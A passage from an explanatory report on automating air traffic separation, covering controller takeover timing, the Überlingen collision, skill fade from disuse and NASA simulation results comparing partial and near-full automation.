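Dekker and Woods argue that if controllers take over when an alarm goes off, the software's designer has to choose the timing in advance for every situation. If the alarm comes late, the controller takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. If it comes early, many of the warnings concern problems that would have gone away on their own.

Existing alerts show signs of coming too early. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which used data from en route centres, approach control and towers, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief. This doesn't mean they were all premature, since controllers have often already acted by the time an alert appears.

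A threshold also leaves only two ways of working, fully automatic before the alarm and fully manual after it. Dekker and Woods prefer software that continuously shows how difficult it is to keep the traffic within limits, so that the controller can look into a problem before the software can no longer handle it. They did not build or test such a system. They also found that less detailed intervention could sometimes be enough. In one incident, the controllers thought it easier to tell all aircraft which area to avoid than to tell each one where to go.

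### NASA's simulation of sudden conflicts

In a NASA simulation in July 2008, software managed all the aircraft at two and three times normal traffic levels, and controllers had to take over when scripted events created conflicts at short notice. They resolved about 75% of these conflicts. Some of the failures were due to late detection. In others, the controller and the software issued turns that counteracted each other.

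Two sensible turns can cancel each other out. Suppose two airliners are flying head-on, 37 miles apart. The software turns the eastbound one 30 degrees to the right, and at the same moment the controller turns the westbound one 30 degrees to the left. Both aircraft are now moving south at the same rate, so they are still going to meet. Either turn alone would have made them pass more than 8 miles apart.

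Mistakes of this kind can come from mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong or unsure about what the automation is doing or who is in charge. A controller who sees a conflict with two minutes left may not know whether the software is about to act on it. Waiting to find out uses time the controller may not have, but acting immediately risks contradicting an instruction the software is already sending.

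The 75% figure is an unreliable estimate of how often controllers would succeed because the analysis covered only three of them, so one person's habits could shift the result considerably. The scripted conflicts were also probably more frequent than real ones, which gave the controllers reason to expect trouble. A controller at the end of a quiet shift might do worse. Still, the simulation shows that experienced controllers can fail at this task even when sitting at the display and paying attention.

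### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on both aircraft. The Zurich control centre was responsible for both flights, and both aircraft carried the collision avoidance system TCAS. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU).

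| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 min 21 s | The Tupolev's crew first calls Zurich at 36,000 feet, a level the Boeing has just reached; the aircraft are about 64 miles apart |
| 2 min 8 s | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre |
| 1 min 43 s | Last chance to order a normal descent that would preserve separation |
| 50 s | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
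| 43 s | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's crew starts to descend |
| 32 s | An audible conflict alert goes off in Zurich, and nobody hears it |
| 29 s | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, and the controller does not hear it |
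| 8 s | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a usual practice on quiet nights that the company's management had tolerated for years. The controller had to move between two workstations to handle a delayed flight into Friedrichshafen, and spent time trying to phone that airport on a faulty line. Technicians working on the control centre's systems had also disabled the visual conflict alert, and nobody had told the controller. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, which the BFU concluded would have left ample time to keep the aircraft properly separated.

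When the controller did act, the instruction took nearly eight seconds to say, and TCAS issued its own advisory as the message ended. Together, the instruction and the TCAS advisory put both aircraft into a descent. According to the BFU, either could have prevented the collision. The TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately, and the controller's instruction would also have worked if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down.

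The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The rules did not clearly forbid following the controller instead of TCAS. International guidance left room for the pilot's judgement, the Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's crew had not trained with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in one, but their scenarios did not include an advisory that contradicted a controller.

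The controller had no direct way of knowing what TCAS had advised, because the equipment's function for sending advisories to the ground was not yet in use. The radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's spoken report overlapped with a call from the flight to Friedrichshafen. After seeing the Tupolev start to descend, the controller considered the problem solved and went back to the other workstation. The BFU doubted that even a controller who noticed both aircraft descending could have worked out a safe instruction in the remaining seconds.

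### What carries over to ground automation

The Überlingen collision is weak evidence about controllers who supervise software. The controller was separating the traffic himself that night, and no ground automation had authority to do it. He noticed the conflict late because of poor staffing, distraction and missing equipment. There is no sign that he lost track of the traffic because he had been monitoring for too long, or that he trusted a conflict aid too much.

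The clash between two correct solutions carries over much better to a controller and a ground system that can both send instructions to the same pair of aircraft. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction to descend and the TCAS advisories were each sound only as long as nobody else changed the situation, like the opposing turns in the worked example. The controller and TCAS had no link between them. Such a clash should be easier to prevent on the ground, where the controller and the software can work through one computer. The display can show the controller what the software has sent, and the software can withhold a turn instruction when the controller has already given one.

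The aircraft would still carry TCAS, which also issues instructions. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the closest approach and a resolution advisory about 35 seconds before. For the head-on airliners in the time budget, these come about 29 and 16 seconds before they lose separation. A supervisor who needs a minute or more to respond to a 90-second warning could therefore be giving an instruction just as TCAS issues one. The controller's instruction may directly contradict TCAS if it changes the aircraft's altitude, but not if it is only a turn, because TCAS orders only climbs and descents.

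The controller knew that the radar was in a reduced mode that called for wider spacing, but not that this mode had also removed a safety net, the visual alert. More automation means more functions that can stop working without the controller knowing, and a controller supervising them who doesn't know which ones are working cannot judge when to step in.

### Letting the software make the last manoeuvre

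One way to save time is to leave the controller out of late conflicts. NASA's TSAFE does this by automatically sending a turn instruction when two minutes or less remain. In the head-on example, software that needed one second to choose a turn would save most of the controller's 18 seconds. If the crew then responded as fast as they do by radio, the aircraft would pass 5.7 miles apart after a 90-second warning, compared with 4.5 miles when a controller decides.

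Part of the delay remains because the pilot still has to respond. In the recordings Cardosi and colleagues used, transmission and reply together took 4 to 40 seconds. *Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances* (Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) treats this delay as one of the human uncertainties that automated systems must adapt to.

The arrangement also needs a firm rule about who is in charge. The BFU concluded that TCAS can work only if crews follow a resolution advisory without delay and then report it. In *AIRHILT*, Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) also conclude from Überlingen that the advisories must always take precedence over a controller's clearance. A similar rule for ground software would require controllers to leave a pair of aircraft alone once the software had instructed a turn. This would prevent opposing turns but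 remove the override that almost all the controllers in de Rooij's experiments wanted.

Controllers may have good reason to want to be able to override the automation. In the 1992 test, they rejected 65 of the 258 suggestions they evaluated, about a quarter, mostly because they thought the suggested manoeuvre was too small or would create a conflict with a neighbouring aircraft. They may have been wrong about some of these, and newer software should check neighbouring traffic better. But if even a few of their objections were justified, a strict ban on overriding would sometimes force controllers to let a bad turn go ahead.

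Software can also adapt when people don't do what it expects. Before the Überlingen accident, developers had already designed a change to TCAS that made it readier to reverse an advisory. According to a later Eurocontrol analysis, the modified system would have reversed its first advisories, and the aircraft would have passed with enough vertical distance between them if the Boeing's crew had followed its new advisory. Ground software could likewise recalculate as soon as a controller's instruction made its plan unsafe. This is less restrictive than locking the controller out, but each reversal takes seconds and may confuse the crew.

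### Guaranteeing the controller enough time

The other option is to guarantee the controller a minimum warning time. For the head-on pair, a 30-degree turn and a slow response add up to 117 seconds, so two minutes would cover about 95% of responses to a ready-made suggestion. A controller who has to find a solution unaided would need longer, and three minutes would be safer.

No designer can promise two minutes' warning of every conflict, because some begin with an unexpected manoeuvre. Suppose two airliners are flying side by side, 10 miles apart, and one unexpectedly turns 30 degrees towards the other. If the turn takes 28 seconds, as in the time budget, they lose separation about 91 seconds after it begins, so even software that detects the turn at once cannot give two minutes' warning. To guarantee two minutes, the aircraft would have to fly about 11.7 miles apart, more than twice the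 legal minimum. If one aircraft is 1,000 feet directly above another and starts to descend, they lose separation almost at once. Enough extra space would solve both problems, but it would use up the capacity that the automation is supposed to create.

Reserving time for the controller also limits what the software can suggest, since a manoeuvre must still work after the delay. Between the two tests of the 1992 software, its designers raised the time allowed for the controller and pilot from 24 to 40 seconds. The share of alerts for which controllers found no suggestion rose from 11% to 28%, partly because more aircraft were flying under visual rules, for which the software often had no suggestion.

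The Überlingen collision shows that an early warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The Karlsruhe controllers had more than two minutes' warning and tried 11 times to telephone Zurich, but the main lines were out of service for most of that time. Their rules did not allow them to instruct another centre's aircraft without coordinating with that centre first.

A guaranteed warning suits conflicts that the software can predict but not solve. In NASA's 2012 design, these could appear in yellow several minutes ahead, which is long enough for a controller to study the surrounding traffic. When the software detects a sudden conflict, the shortage of time is a reason to let it act, provided that it and the controller cannot send opposing instructions. If the software misses a conflict, it can neither turn an aircraft nor warn anyone, so the controller has to find the conflict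 by scanning more aircraft than one person can follow. If the controller misses it too, only TCAS and the pilots can prevent a collision.

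## Loss of skill over months and years

Most of the professional controllers in these experiments had spent years separating aircraft themselves. A controller who has supervised software for ten years, or has never done anything else, might do worse with the same warning.

A control centre can lose the skill of separating aircraft in three ways. Trained controllers can forget it because they no longer use it. New controllers may never acquire it because software already does the work when they arrive. The centre may also run out of people who can teach it. Refresher training can help controllers who have forgotten the skill but not those who never learned it, and all training depends on instructors who can still do the job.

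### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, where operators watch over automatic controls. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs more skill than routine control, but the operator is short of practice because the automation now handles the routine cases.

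Lack of practice also makes faults harder to diagnose. If the plant responds oddly to an adjustment, an operator who is out of practice cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong. An out-of-practice controller could similarly struggle to tell whether two aircraft keep converging after a turn because the pilot was slow to respond, the wind is stronger than forecast, or the turn was too small.

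Bainbridge also argued that people recall knowledge more efficiently when they use it often, so disuse leads to forgetting. People develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone will not give it to a newcomer. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. The paper offers few measurements to support its argument, but if the argument is right, a successful trial with experienced controllers is a poor guide to how the same system would work 30 years later.

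Invented but plausible figures illustrate how much practice controllers could lose. A controller who spends 1,000 hours a year on a sector with 60 conflicts an hour deals with about 60,000 conflicts. If software solves 99% of them, the controller solves 600, and if it solves 99.9%, the controller solves only 60, which are likely to be the awkward ones.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Half an hour in each of 200 shifts would give the controller in this example about 6,000 conflicts a year, ten times as many as the 600 exceptions. But a controller could hardly do this in traffic as heavy as in NASA's most automated simulation, unless someone thinned it out first. (Other ways of sharing the work might also preserve practice.)

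The alternative is to train controllers in a simulator. Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least experience of taking over. That spending could be hard to justify to a manager who bought the automation to save money.

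### The skills most at risk

*Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements* (Voller and Low, 2004) describes EUROCONTROL's attempt to predict which skills a new system would affect before anyone installed it. An analyst lists what the software does, then uses a set of tables to link those functions to the controller's mental processes, the processes to tasks, and the tasks to skills. For example, software that predicts flight paths saves the controller from having to find the information and project the paths, which are both part of diagnosing a conflict. If the software detected every conflict, the controller might only need to solve them.

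The researchers checked the method in June 2002, during the last two days of a data link trial at EUROCONTROL's experimental centre in France. Seven working controllers reported which skills had changed. Each of the 35 predicted changes was noticed by at least one controller, and 26 were noticed by four or more. Five controllers reported a change in prioritising their own tasks, four in identifying, preventing and resolving conflicts, and four in evaluating plans against the expected traffic.

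However, a change in skill is not necessarily a loss. The method was poor at predicting how much a skill would change, or whether a small change would be an increase or a decrease. It also missed some changes altogether, including one that all seven controllers reported in how they used notes and physical cues as reminders.

The trial tested a new way of sending messages, not automated separation, and the controllers agreed that they still had to recognise conflicts and choose solutions themselves. The skills that clearly declined were handling paper strips and talking on the radio. The method's logic has to be extended to cover automation that makes decisions, as the table does for a conflict probe and for NASA's Maximum stage, in which software solved the routine conflicts.

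| Skill | Practice left with a conflict probe | Practice left in the Maximum stage |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two paths will pass too close | Some, when checking alerts and scanning for misses | Little, unless the controller checks the software |
| Choosing a remedy and fitting it into a plan | Nearly all | Only for conflicts the software cannot solve |
| Prioritising under load | Nearly all | Mainly when several exceptions come at once |
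| Giving instructions by radio | Nearly all | Little, since every aircraft has data link |

Planning skills may be at more risk than the table suggests. In NASA's 2015 tests, controllers planned less when software found the conflicts, even though they still knew how to plan. A controller who worked that way for years would get little practice at planning, even on the conflicts left to them.

### Manual skill and catching failures

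A decline in manual skill may still matter when controllers supervise software, because the two tasks seem to draw on some of the same abilities. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) first had participants judge whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict by comparing when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. Then, in a simulated sector, participants supervised software that detected and resolved conflicts for them, either partly or fully, and sometimes failed. Those who had done better on the manual test intervened faster and more accurately.

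This supports Bainbridge's argument, but it compares different people at one time, not the same people before and after a loss of practice. The better participants may have been quicker or more attentive at everything. If so, the performance of a controller who lost some manual skill but stayed as attentive might decline less than the comparison suggests. Manual skill also left a substantial share of the differences between people unexplained.

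Some of the rest may come from a person's state at the time. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students supervise software that dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts. For half of the students, the software solved conflicts itself. For the others, it only highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. The students who made the decision themselves were faster to resolve the conflicts the software missed.

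All the students had practised the task by hand for half an hour, and they were randomly assigned to groups, so the groups probably did not differ in skill. The slower responses therefore came from supervising more capable software, not from forgetting. Students also caught fewer of the conflicts the software had missed when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average. Keeping manual skill high would therefore remove only one cause of late intervention.

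The size of these effects can't be assumed to hold for working controllers, because the 2025 study used students, a sector with a median of eight aircraft, and software that failed one time in five.

### A direct test of forgetting

In a Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre study, *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022) tried to measure skill loss in controllers themselves. They tested five military approach controllers twice in a training simulator, two to four months apart. Each session used a busy scenario based on the hardest examination for such controllers. At the end, the landing guidance system failed and the controller had to guide an aircraft in by radar, a task that is rare in real life and that controllers are therefore likely to forget.

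The results showed no clear change between the sessions. Because there were only five participants, the researchers ran no statistical tests, and only a very large decline would have been noticeable. Two of the five kept working operational shifts between sessions, so they had little break from busy traffic. Participants who first performed below standard had to retrain to an acceptable level before the gap began.

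The first session may be more informative than the comparison. Two of the participants were instructors who worked no operational shifts and had not handled complex traffic for 18 months. One needed full extra training afterwards, and the other needed none. A licensed controller who was handling complex traffic at work also needed some extra training. People evidently differ a good deal, and time away alone does not predict performance well. The researchers' model of retention also includes the quality of the original training, the task, the person and the conditions, and it predicts that experienced people keep their skills longer.

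None of the studies described here has followed controllers through years of automated separation, because no centre yet runs software that makes most of the separation decisions. The case for long-term forgetting is therefore based on theory, short experiments and periods when controllers lost practice for other reasons.

### The traffic collapse of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic created the largest such period. Air traffic in Europe fell by up to 95%. On one day in the first year of the pandemic, the UK provider NATS handled 2,886 flights, compared with peaks of well over 8,000 the summer before (NATS's *COVID and the impact on controller training*). Controllers stopped using some techniques entirely. Austro Control (2021), which runs air traffic control in Austria, gave the example of putting arriving aircraft into holding patterns and managing the resulting stacks, which is unnecessary when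 there is no queue.

Vink (2021), in *The Effect to Human Performance and Wellbeing*, surveyed 94 Austrian controllers in July 2020, 28% of those invited. Forty per cent were worried about skill fade, and about two-thirds rated the mental demands of their work as low or very low. Vink concluded from this survey, a survey of engineers, and incident data that technical skills had not degraded. Human factors contributed to incidents about as much as normal from July to December 2020, but the kinds of error changed, and people returning from long leave cited being "rusty" as a reason for some incidents.

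That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the survey took place only about four months after traffic fell and controllers were judging themselves. Light traffic also hides a loss of skill, since a controller who has become slow at handling 18 aircraft may manage six without difficulty. Vink credited the result partly to simulator training, briefings and controllers' efforts to maintain their skills. If that is right, the finding is that controllers can keep their skills through some months of light traffic when their employer helps them practise.

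The pandemic also removed a different part of the job than automation would. Controllers had few aircraft, but they still found the conflicts, chose the solutions and spoke to the pilots. They mainly lost practice at handling many aircraft at once. A controller supervising NASA's software would have plenty of traffic but make few decisions, and would probably lose judgement and planning skills as well. The skill loss seen during the pandemic is therefore likely to understate the effect of years of supervision.

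Evidence from pilots also suggests that skills fade without practice, but it is no stronger. The National reported a surge in American pilots telling NASA's safety reporting system that they had made errors, such as forgetting to turn on the de-icing system, through lack of flying. These reports are voluntary, and heavy publicity about skill fade may have made pilots more likely to blame it.

### Rules on recent practice

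In its *Safety Issue Report* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treated the loss of skills and knowledge through lack of recent practice as a safety issue. A European controller's licence carries a unit endorsement, which permits work at a particular unit as long as the controller keeps meeting its requirements. EASA's *Maintenance of ATCO skills* (2021) expected light traffic to make those requirements difficult to meet, and noted that most EU countries had used a flexibility provision as a temporary solution. Authorities therefore relaxed the rules on practice when practice was hardest to get, presumably to avoid losing qualified staff.

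In December 2020, the international controllers' federation warned that low traffic and protective measures might have affected controllers' competence worldwide (IFATCA, 2020). EASA advised providers to include simulator sessions in regular shifts, with heavy traffic and a focus on less common operations. Spain's ENAIRE used online material and simulator sessions to refresh techniques that real traffic no longer required, according to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin 2020 Issue 1* (2020). NATS ran its "regeneration" programme before traffic returned (*Getting ready for regeneration*, 2021). Neither account includes before-and-after scores, so they cannot show how much skill controllers had lost or how quickly they regained it.

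EASA also asked controllers to identify what they had practised least and to request help if they doubted their competence. This advice depends on controllers noticing their own decline. In the FAA's monitoring study, controllers felt no less aware of the traffic when their answers were slowest, and a gradual loss of skill over years may be even harder to notice.

The pandemic rules would need rethinking for an automated centre. One provider told ATC Network that its regulator had set no minimum amount of traffic. A requirement based on hours at the display, or on the number of aircraft in the sector, would not reveal a lack of practice, because a controller supervising software could meet it without solving a single conflict. Counting the conflicts a controller solves unaided, in real traffic or a simulator, would measure practice more directly.

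Skills would also be harder to recover. EASA said that daily work would refresh controllers' skills if traffic returned gradually, but that a rapid return would leave too little time to readapt without special measures. It suggested planning spare capacity, for instance 10% above the forecast traffic. When automation fails, controllers can go from doing almost none of the work to doing all of it within seconds, with only the practice they already have to rely on.

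### What Air France 447 can and cannot show

Aviation's usual example of lost skill is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which stalled and fell into the Atlantic after faulty airspeed readings led the automatic flight system to hand control to the pilots. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, a paper about ships, presents the accident as a case of skill degradation. It also cites a warning from the airline association IATA that continuous use of automation can weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and notes that guidelines now recommend regular manual flying.

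But the investigators, as quoted in the paper, found "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". On that evidence, the accident is a better example of pilots never acquiring a skill than of pilots losing one, and regular practice would have helped only if it had included flying by hand at high altitude.

The comparison with controllers is also loose. Manual flying depends partly on physical control and the feel of the aircraft, while separation depends on judgement, planning and speech, and these skills may fade at different rates. A pilot can practise by switching off the autopilot on a quiet flight, which affects only one aircraft, whereas a controller who switched off the automation in a busy sector would affect every aircraft in it. The narrower lesson for air traffic control is that training has to deliberately cover any part of the job that automation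 normally handles, because controllers will not practise it in their daily work.

### Trainees who learn alongside automation

Controllers now learn much of their trade by trial and error in simulators. According to Borst, Visser and colleagues in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, training takes up to four years, and instructors add unexpected disturbances so that trainees don't rely on one trick for every problem. If software solved the conflicts in those exercises, trainees would see good solutions without having to find them. Sethumadhavan's novices, who learned with automation from the start, were slower to notice a collision when the automation failed.

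In 2016, Borst and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether a different kind of display could help people learn. Their Solution Space Diagram shows every combination of speed and heading that a selected aircraft could fly, without recommending one. Triangles mark the combinations that would lead to a loss of separation with a nearby aircraft. If the arrow for the aircraft's present speed and heading ends inside a triangle, there is a conflict, and the trainee can see the smallest turn that would resolve it.

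The triangle follows from relative motion. Two aircraft *d* miles apart will lose separation if the velocity of one relative to the other points within an angle of arcsin(5 ÷ *d*) of the line between them. That angle is about 7 degrees at 40 miles and 30 degrees at 10, so the triangle widens as the aircraft approach. A trainee can see from this why an early turn can be small, which they could not learn from a rule such as "act early".

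Sixteen aerospace students took part in two sessions with a day between them. All learned five types of conflict and a recommended solution for each, such as turning the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. Half of them also trained with the diagram. At the end, everyone worked on an ordinary radar display without the diagram. The test scenarios included a third aircraft, which made the recommended solution wrong in two of the five.

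The researchers analysed results from 14 students, seven from each group, and found no significant overall difference in performance. Two scenarios called for a different solution. In one, where the paths crossed at right angles, three students who had trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one who had trained with it. In the other, a head-on conflict, the diagram group had more trouble recognising the problem. With groups this small, either difference could easily be due to chance.

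Students in the diagram group reflected more on their solutions and took longer to act. In training, they had used the diagram to judge exactly when to put an aircraft back on course. Without it, they tended to do so too early and then had to correct it. They seem to have learned to read the timing off the display instead of estimating it, though Borst and colleagues thought that the extra reflection might help over a longer course. Two days are too short to tell, and the students learned only to turn aircraft at a single altitude. Trainees who use such a display probably need regular sessions without it well before their final test.

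### Losing the teachers

A centre could restore both forgotten and missing skills as long as it had good instructors. During the pandemic, EASA was particularly concerned that instructors who teach trainees on live traffic had lost competence because they had done little or no teaching. It had the same concern about the assessors who decide whether a controller is fit to work. An automated centre would have plenty of traffic, but trainees would have few chances to make the decisions that an instructor needs to see.

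Retirement would make this worse. Suppose a centre hands routine separation to software, and its controllers work for 30 years. If their ages are evenly spread, half of those who once separated traffic by hand will have left after 15 years. The last to leave will be those who were newest at the changeover and have the least manual experience to pass on. By year 25, the most experienced manual controller at the centre would have at most five years of manual experience, gained at least 25 years earlier.

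EASA suggests supplementing simulator sessions with recordings and case studies, which could preserve some of what the older controllers knew. By Bainbridge's reasoning, trainees would learn little from them without practising on similar traffic and seeing the results. A simulator can show whether two aircraft stayed apart, but a skilled observer is needed to notice that a trainee kept them apart by luck. The instructors noticed this when they marked down Hawk for clearances that left no safe fallback. An assessor who had never separated busy traffic by hand might pass the same performance.

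## Whether partial or near-full automation is safer

Lost awareness and fading skill matter most when automation fails. When it works, it may prevent more losses of separation than its failures cause. Automation can help most in heavy traffic, where controllers working by hand make many mistakes.

### Up to three times normal traffic

*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) compared three ways of resolving conflicts. In manual runs, participants worked out each solution with a trial-planning tool. In interactive runs, they could also ask Erzberger's resolution software for a solution, then accept, change or reject it. In automatic runs, the software resolved the conflicts alone. Each participant handled two combined sectors, with about 30 aircraft in normal traffic, 60 in double and 90 in triple.

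Conflicts increase faster than traffic because every extra aircraft can conflict with all the others. Homola assumed that conflicts rise with the square of the traffic and wrote the scenarios to match. A half-hour run had six or eight conflicts in normal traffic, about 32 in double traffic and 61 or 73 in triple. The table gives the average number of losses of separation per run.

| Traffic | Manual | Interactive | Automatic |
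|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

Triple traffic was unmanageable by hand, with almost one loss of separation a minute. Participants gave up on four of these runs, and one retired controller with over 20 years' experience quit both times. Participants rated their peak workload at 6.94 out of 7 on average.

These results strongly support giving controllers the software, but they give little evidence that removing the controller makes traffic safer. The interactive and automatic results were close, and the interactive runs went slightly better in double traffic. The comparison is also rough because the software worked each scenario only once and waited to act until eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation, while participants could act from 12 minutes before.

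The participants' role in the interactive runs also shrank as traffic grew. They used the software for 73% of their resolutions in normal traffic and 96% in triple traffic, and the share of its solutions that they changed or rejected fell from 9% to 3%. In triple traffic they attempted a resolution about every 16 seconds, while controllers in the 1992 test took an average of 18 seconds just to judge a suggestion. Homola's participants approved more of the software's solutions as traffic rose even though they rated them lower, at 5.7 out of 7 in triple traffic against 6.6 in normal traffic. Partial automation can become near-full automation in practice when the person approving the solutions has no time to examine them.

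Homola made the task easier than real control. Participants' only duty was resolving conflicts, every aircraft had data link, and the software detected every conflict. Homola told participants to trust the detection completely and did not test a failure. Only four of the nine participants had been controllers. Even the automatic runs had far too many losses of separation for real traffic, although they lacked the short-range backup in Erzberger's full design.

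### The results of NASA's four stages

NASA's 2012 simulation added that backup, along with handoffs, voice radio and a mix of aircraft with and without data link. Its software detected 2,323 conflicts, and 25 of them became losses of separation. The researchers counted a loss when two aircraft were within 5 nautical miles and 800 feet of each other for at least 12 seconds.

*Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools*, by Gomez, Martin and colleagues, gives the number of conflicts in each stage. It reports 15 losses in the Moderate stage and losses in 1.2% of conflicts, or six, in the Minimum stage. That leaves four losses for the other two stages, which Mercer and colleagues describe as equal.

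| Stage | Aircraft per sector | Conflicts | Losses of separation | Losses per 100 conflicts | Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 390 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Minimum | 22 | 486 | 6 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Moderate | 27 | 727 | 15 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Maximum | 36 | 720 | 2 | 0.3 | 10.9 |

The Moderate stage, in which controllers stayed responsible for separation and had strong tools, accounted for 60% of the losses of separation. The Maximum stage, in which software resolved the routine conflicts, had no more losses than the Baseline stage, which had half the traffic. Controllers never rated their workload above 3 out of 6 in the Maximum stage, and they rated its operations about as acceptable as those of the Baseline stage. In the Moderate stage, they judged operations unsafe in 40% of their acceptability ratings.

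### How far the 2012 comparison goes

Traffic rose along with automation, which makes the Maximum stage's result more impressive. It also makes the Moderate stage hard to judge, because nobody tried to handle 27 aircraft per sector with the Baseline tools. The Moderate tools may have prevented many losses of separation and still left more than occurred in the Baseline stage, with 18 aircraft per sector.

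The stages ran in a fixed order because participants in preparatory runs had trouble keeping track of the differences between stages. By the Maximum stage, the controllers had spent six days in the same airspace, which may have helped them. Practice cannot explain why they did worse in the Moderate stage than in the two before it, but they had only one day of training with that stage's new tools.

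Two losses per stage are too few to show that the Baseline and Maximum stages were equally safe. If the losses were independent events, the true rate in the Maximum stage could plausibly be anywhere from a fourteenth of the Baseline rate to 14 times as high. The gap between 15 losses and two is much harder to attribute to chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 400 tries if both stages had the same underlying rate. The researchers also discounted 23 other losses as artefacts of the simulation, nearly as many as they kept, so the totals depend heavily on that judgement.

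The Maximum stage also seems to have had unusually few conflicts for its traffic. Mercer and colleagues noticed that the Moderate stage had about as many conflicts as the Maximum stage with a quarter fewer aircraft, and suspected that controllers were creating new conflicts while solving old ones. But if conflicts rise with the square of the traffic, the Baseline figure implies 583 for the Minimum stage, 878 for the Moderate and 1,560 for the Maximum. The Minimum and Moderate stages each had 83% of the expected number, while the Maximum stage had only 46%, perhaps because the software checked each new route against all the traffic before sending it. Part of the difference may come from a change in the alert rule, since controllers in the Maximum stage received alerts only for conflicts predicted inside their own sectors.

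The controllers' high ratings of their own awareness are weak evidence for the Maximum stage, because controllers cannot account for things they failed to notice. NASA also did not design the simulation to test failures, so it measured the benefits of near-full automation much more thoroughly than the drawbacks.

An earlier simulation of a similar arrangement had less reassuring results. Homola, Prevot and colleagues (2010), in *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance*, reported that the software and controllers together resolved over 99% of conflicts, but that 20 losses of separation still occurred in the half-hour runs, two at about 1.5 times normal traffic and 18 at about double. Controllers judged operations safe 91% of the time at the lower traffic level and 68% at the higher.

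The number of aircraft does not fully explain these losses. The sector with the most serious losses was one of the smallest and had only the third-highest traffic of the four, but many of its aircraft were climbing or descending through level traffic. It had 55% of the software's last-minute turns. The sector with the second-highest traffic had no serious losses. A traffic limit that is safe in one sector may therefore be unsafe in another, even with the same software.

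### Why partial automation did badly in 2012

In 1998 the National Research Council recommended an arrangement much like the Moderate stage. It advised that for uncertain and risky tasks, automation should at most suggest a preferred action, and that controllers should send the instruction themselves, to encourage them to review it. Designers who wanted more automation would have to prevent the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and ensure that controllers could recover from a failure.

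But controllers in the Moderate stage used the resolution software's solutions for only about one conflict in ten. Gomez and colleagues report that the controllers called up the software for 22% of conflicts and rejected its solution 54% of the time. The controllers did not seem to distrust the software, since they rated their confidence in it at 5.5 out of 7. Gomez and colleagues suggest that controllers kept working out their own solutions and took on the extra task of monitoring the software.

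The mixture of aircraft also made the work harder. Half of the aircraft had data link, and most conflicts involved one aircraft with it and one without. Controllers reported nearly as heavy a load from voice radio as in the Baseline stage, plus a similar load from data link. For short-notice conflicts, they ranked fully automatic turns first, solving the conflict by hand second, and suggested turns last. For conflicts further ahead, however, they ranked software that offered solutions on request above software that sent solutions itself.

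This weakens the case against partial automation. In Homola's interactive runs, every aircraft had data link and people had nothing else to do, and they had about as few losses of separation as the software did alone. In the Moderate stage of the 2012 simulation, controllers had two ways of communicating, a full set of duties and tools they had learned the day before. The two simulations suggest that partial automation can work when the software's suggestions save controllers effort, and can fail when controllers have to check the software on top of their old job. The 2012 simulation did not include the fairest comparison, a stage with the Maximum stage's traffic and full data link in which controllers approved every instruction.

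Gomez and colleagues propose introducing such tools earlier, when traffic reaches perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 times its current level, so that controllers learn them before they need them. They also suggest equipping 75% of aircraft with data link at that stage instead of 50%, and automating each tool either more or less to avoid an intermediate level of automation.

### The trade-off between routine work and failures

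Many researchers expect that more automation will improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

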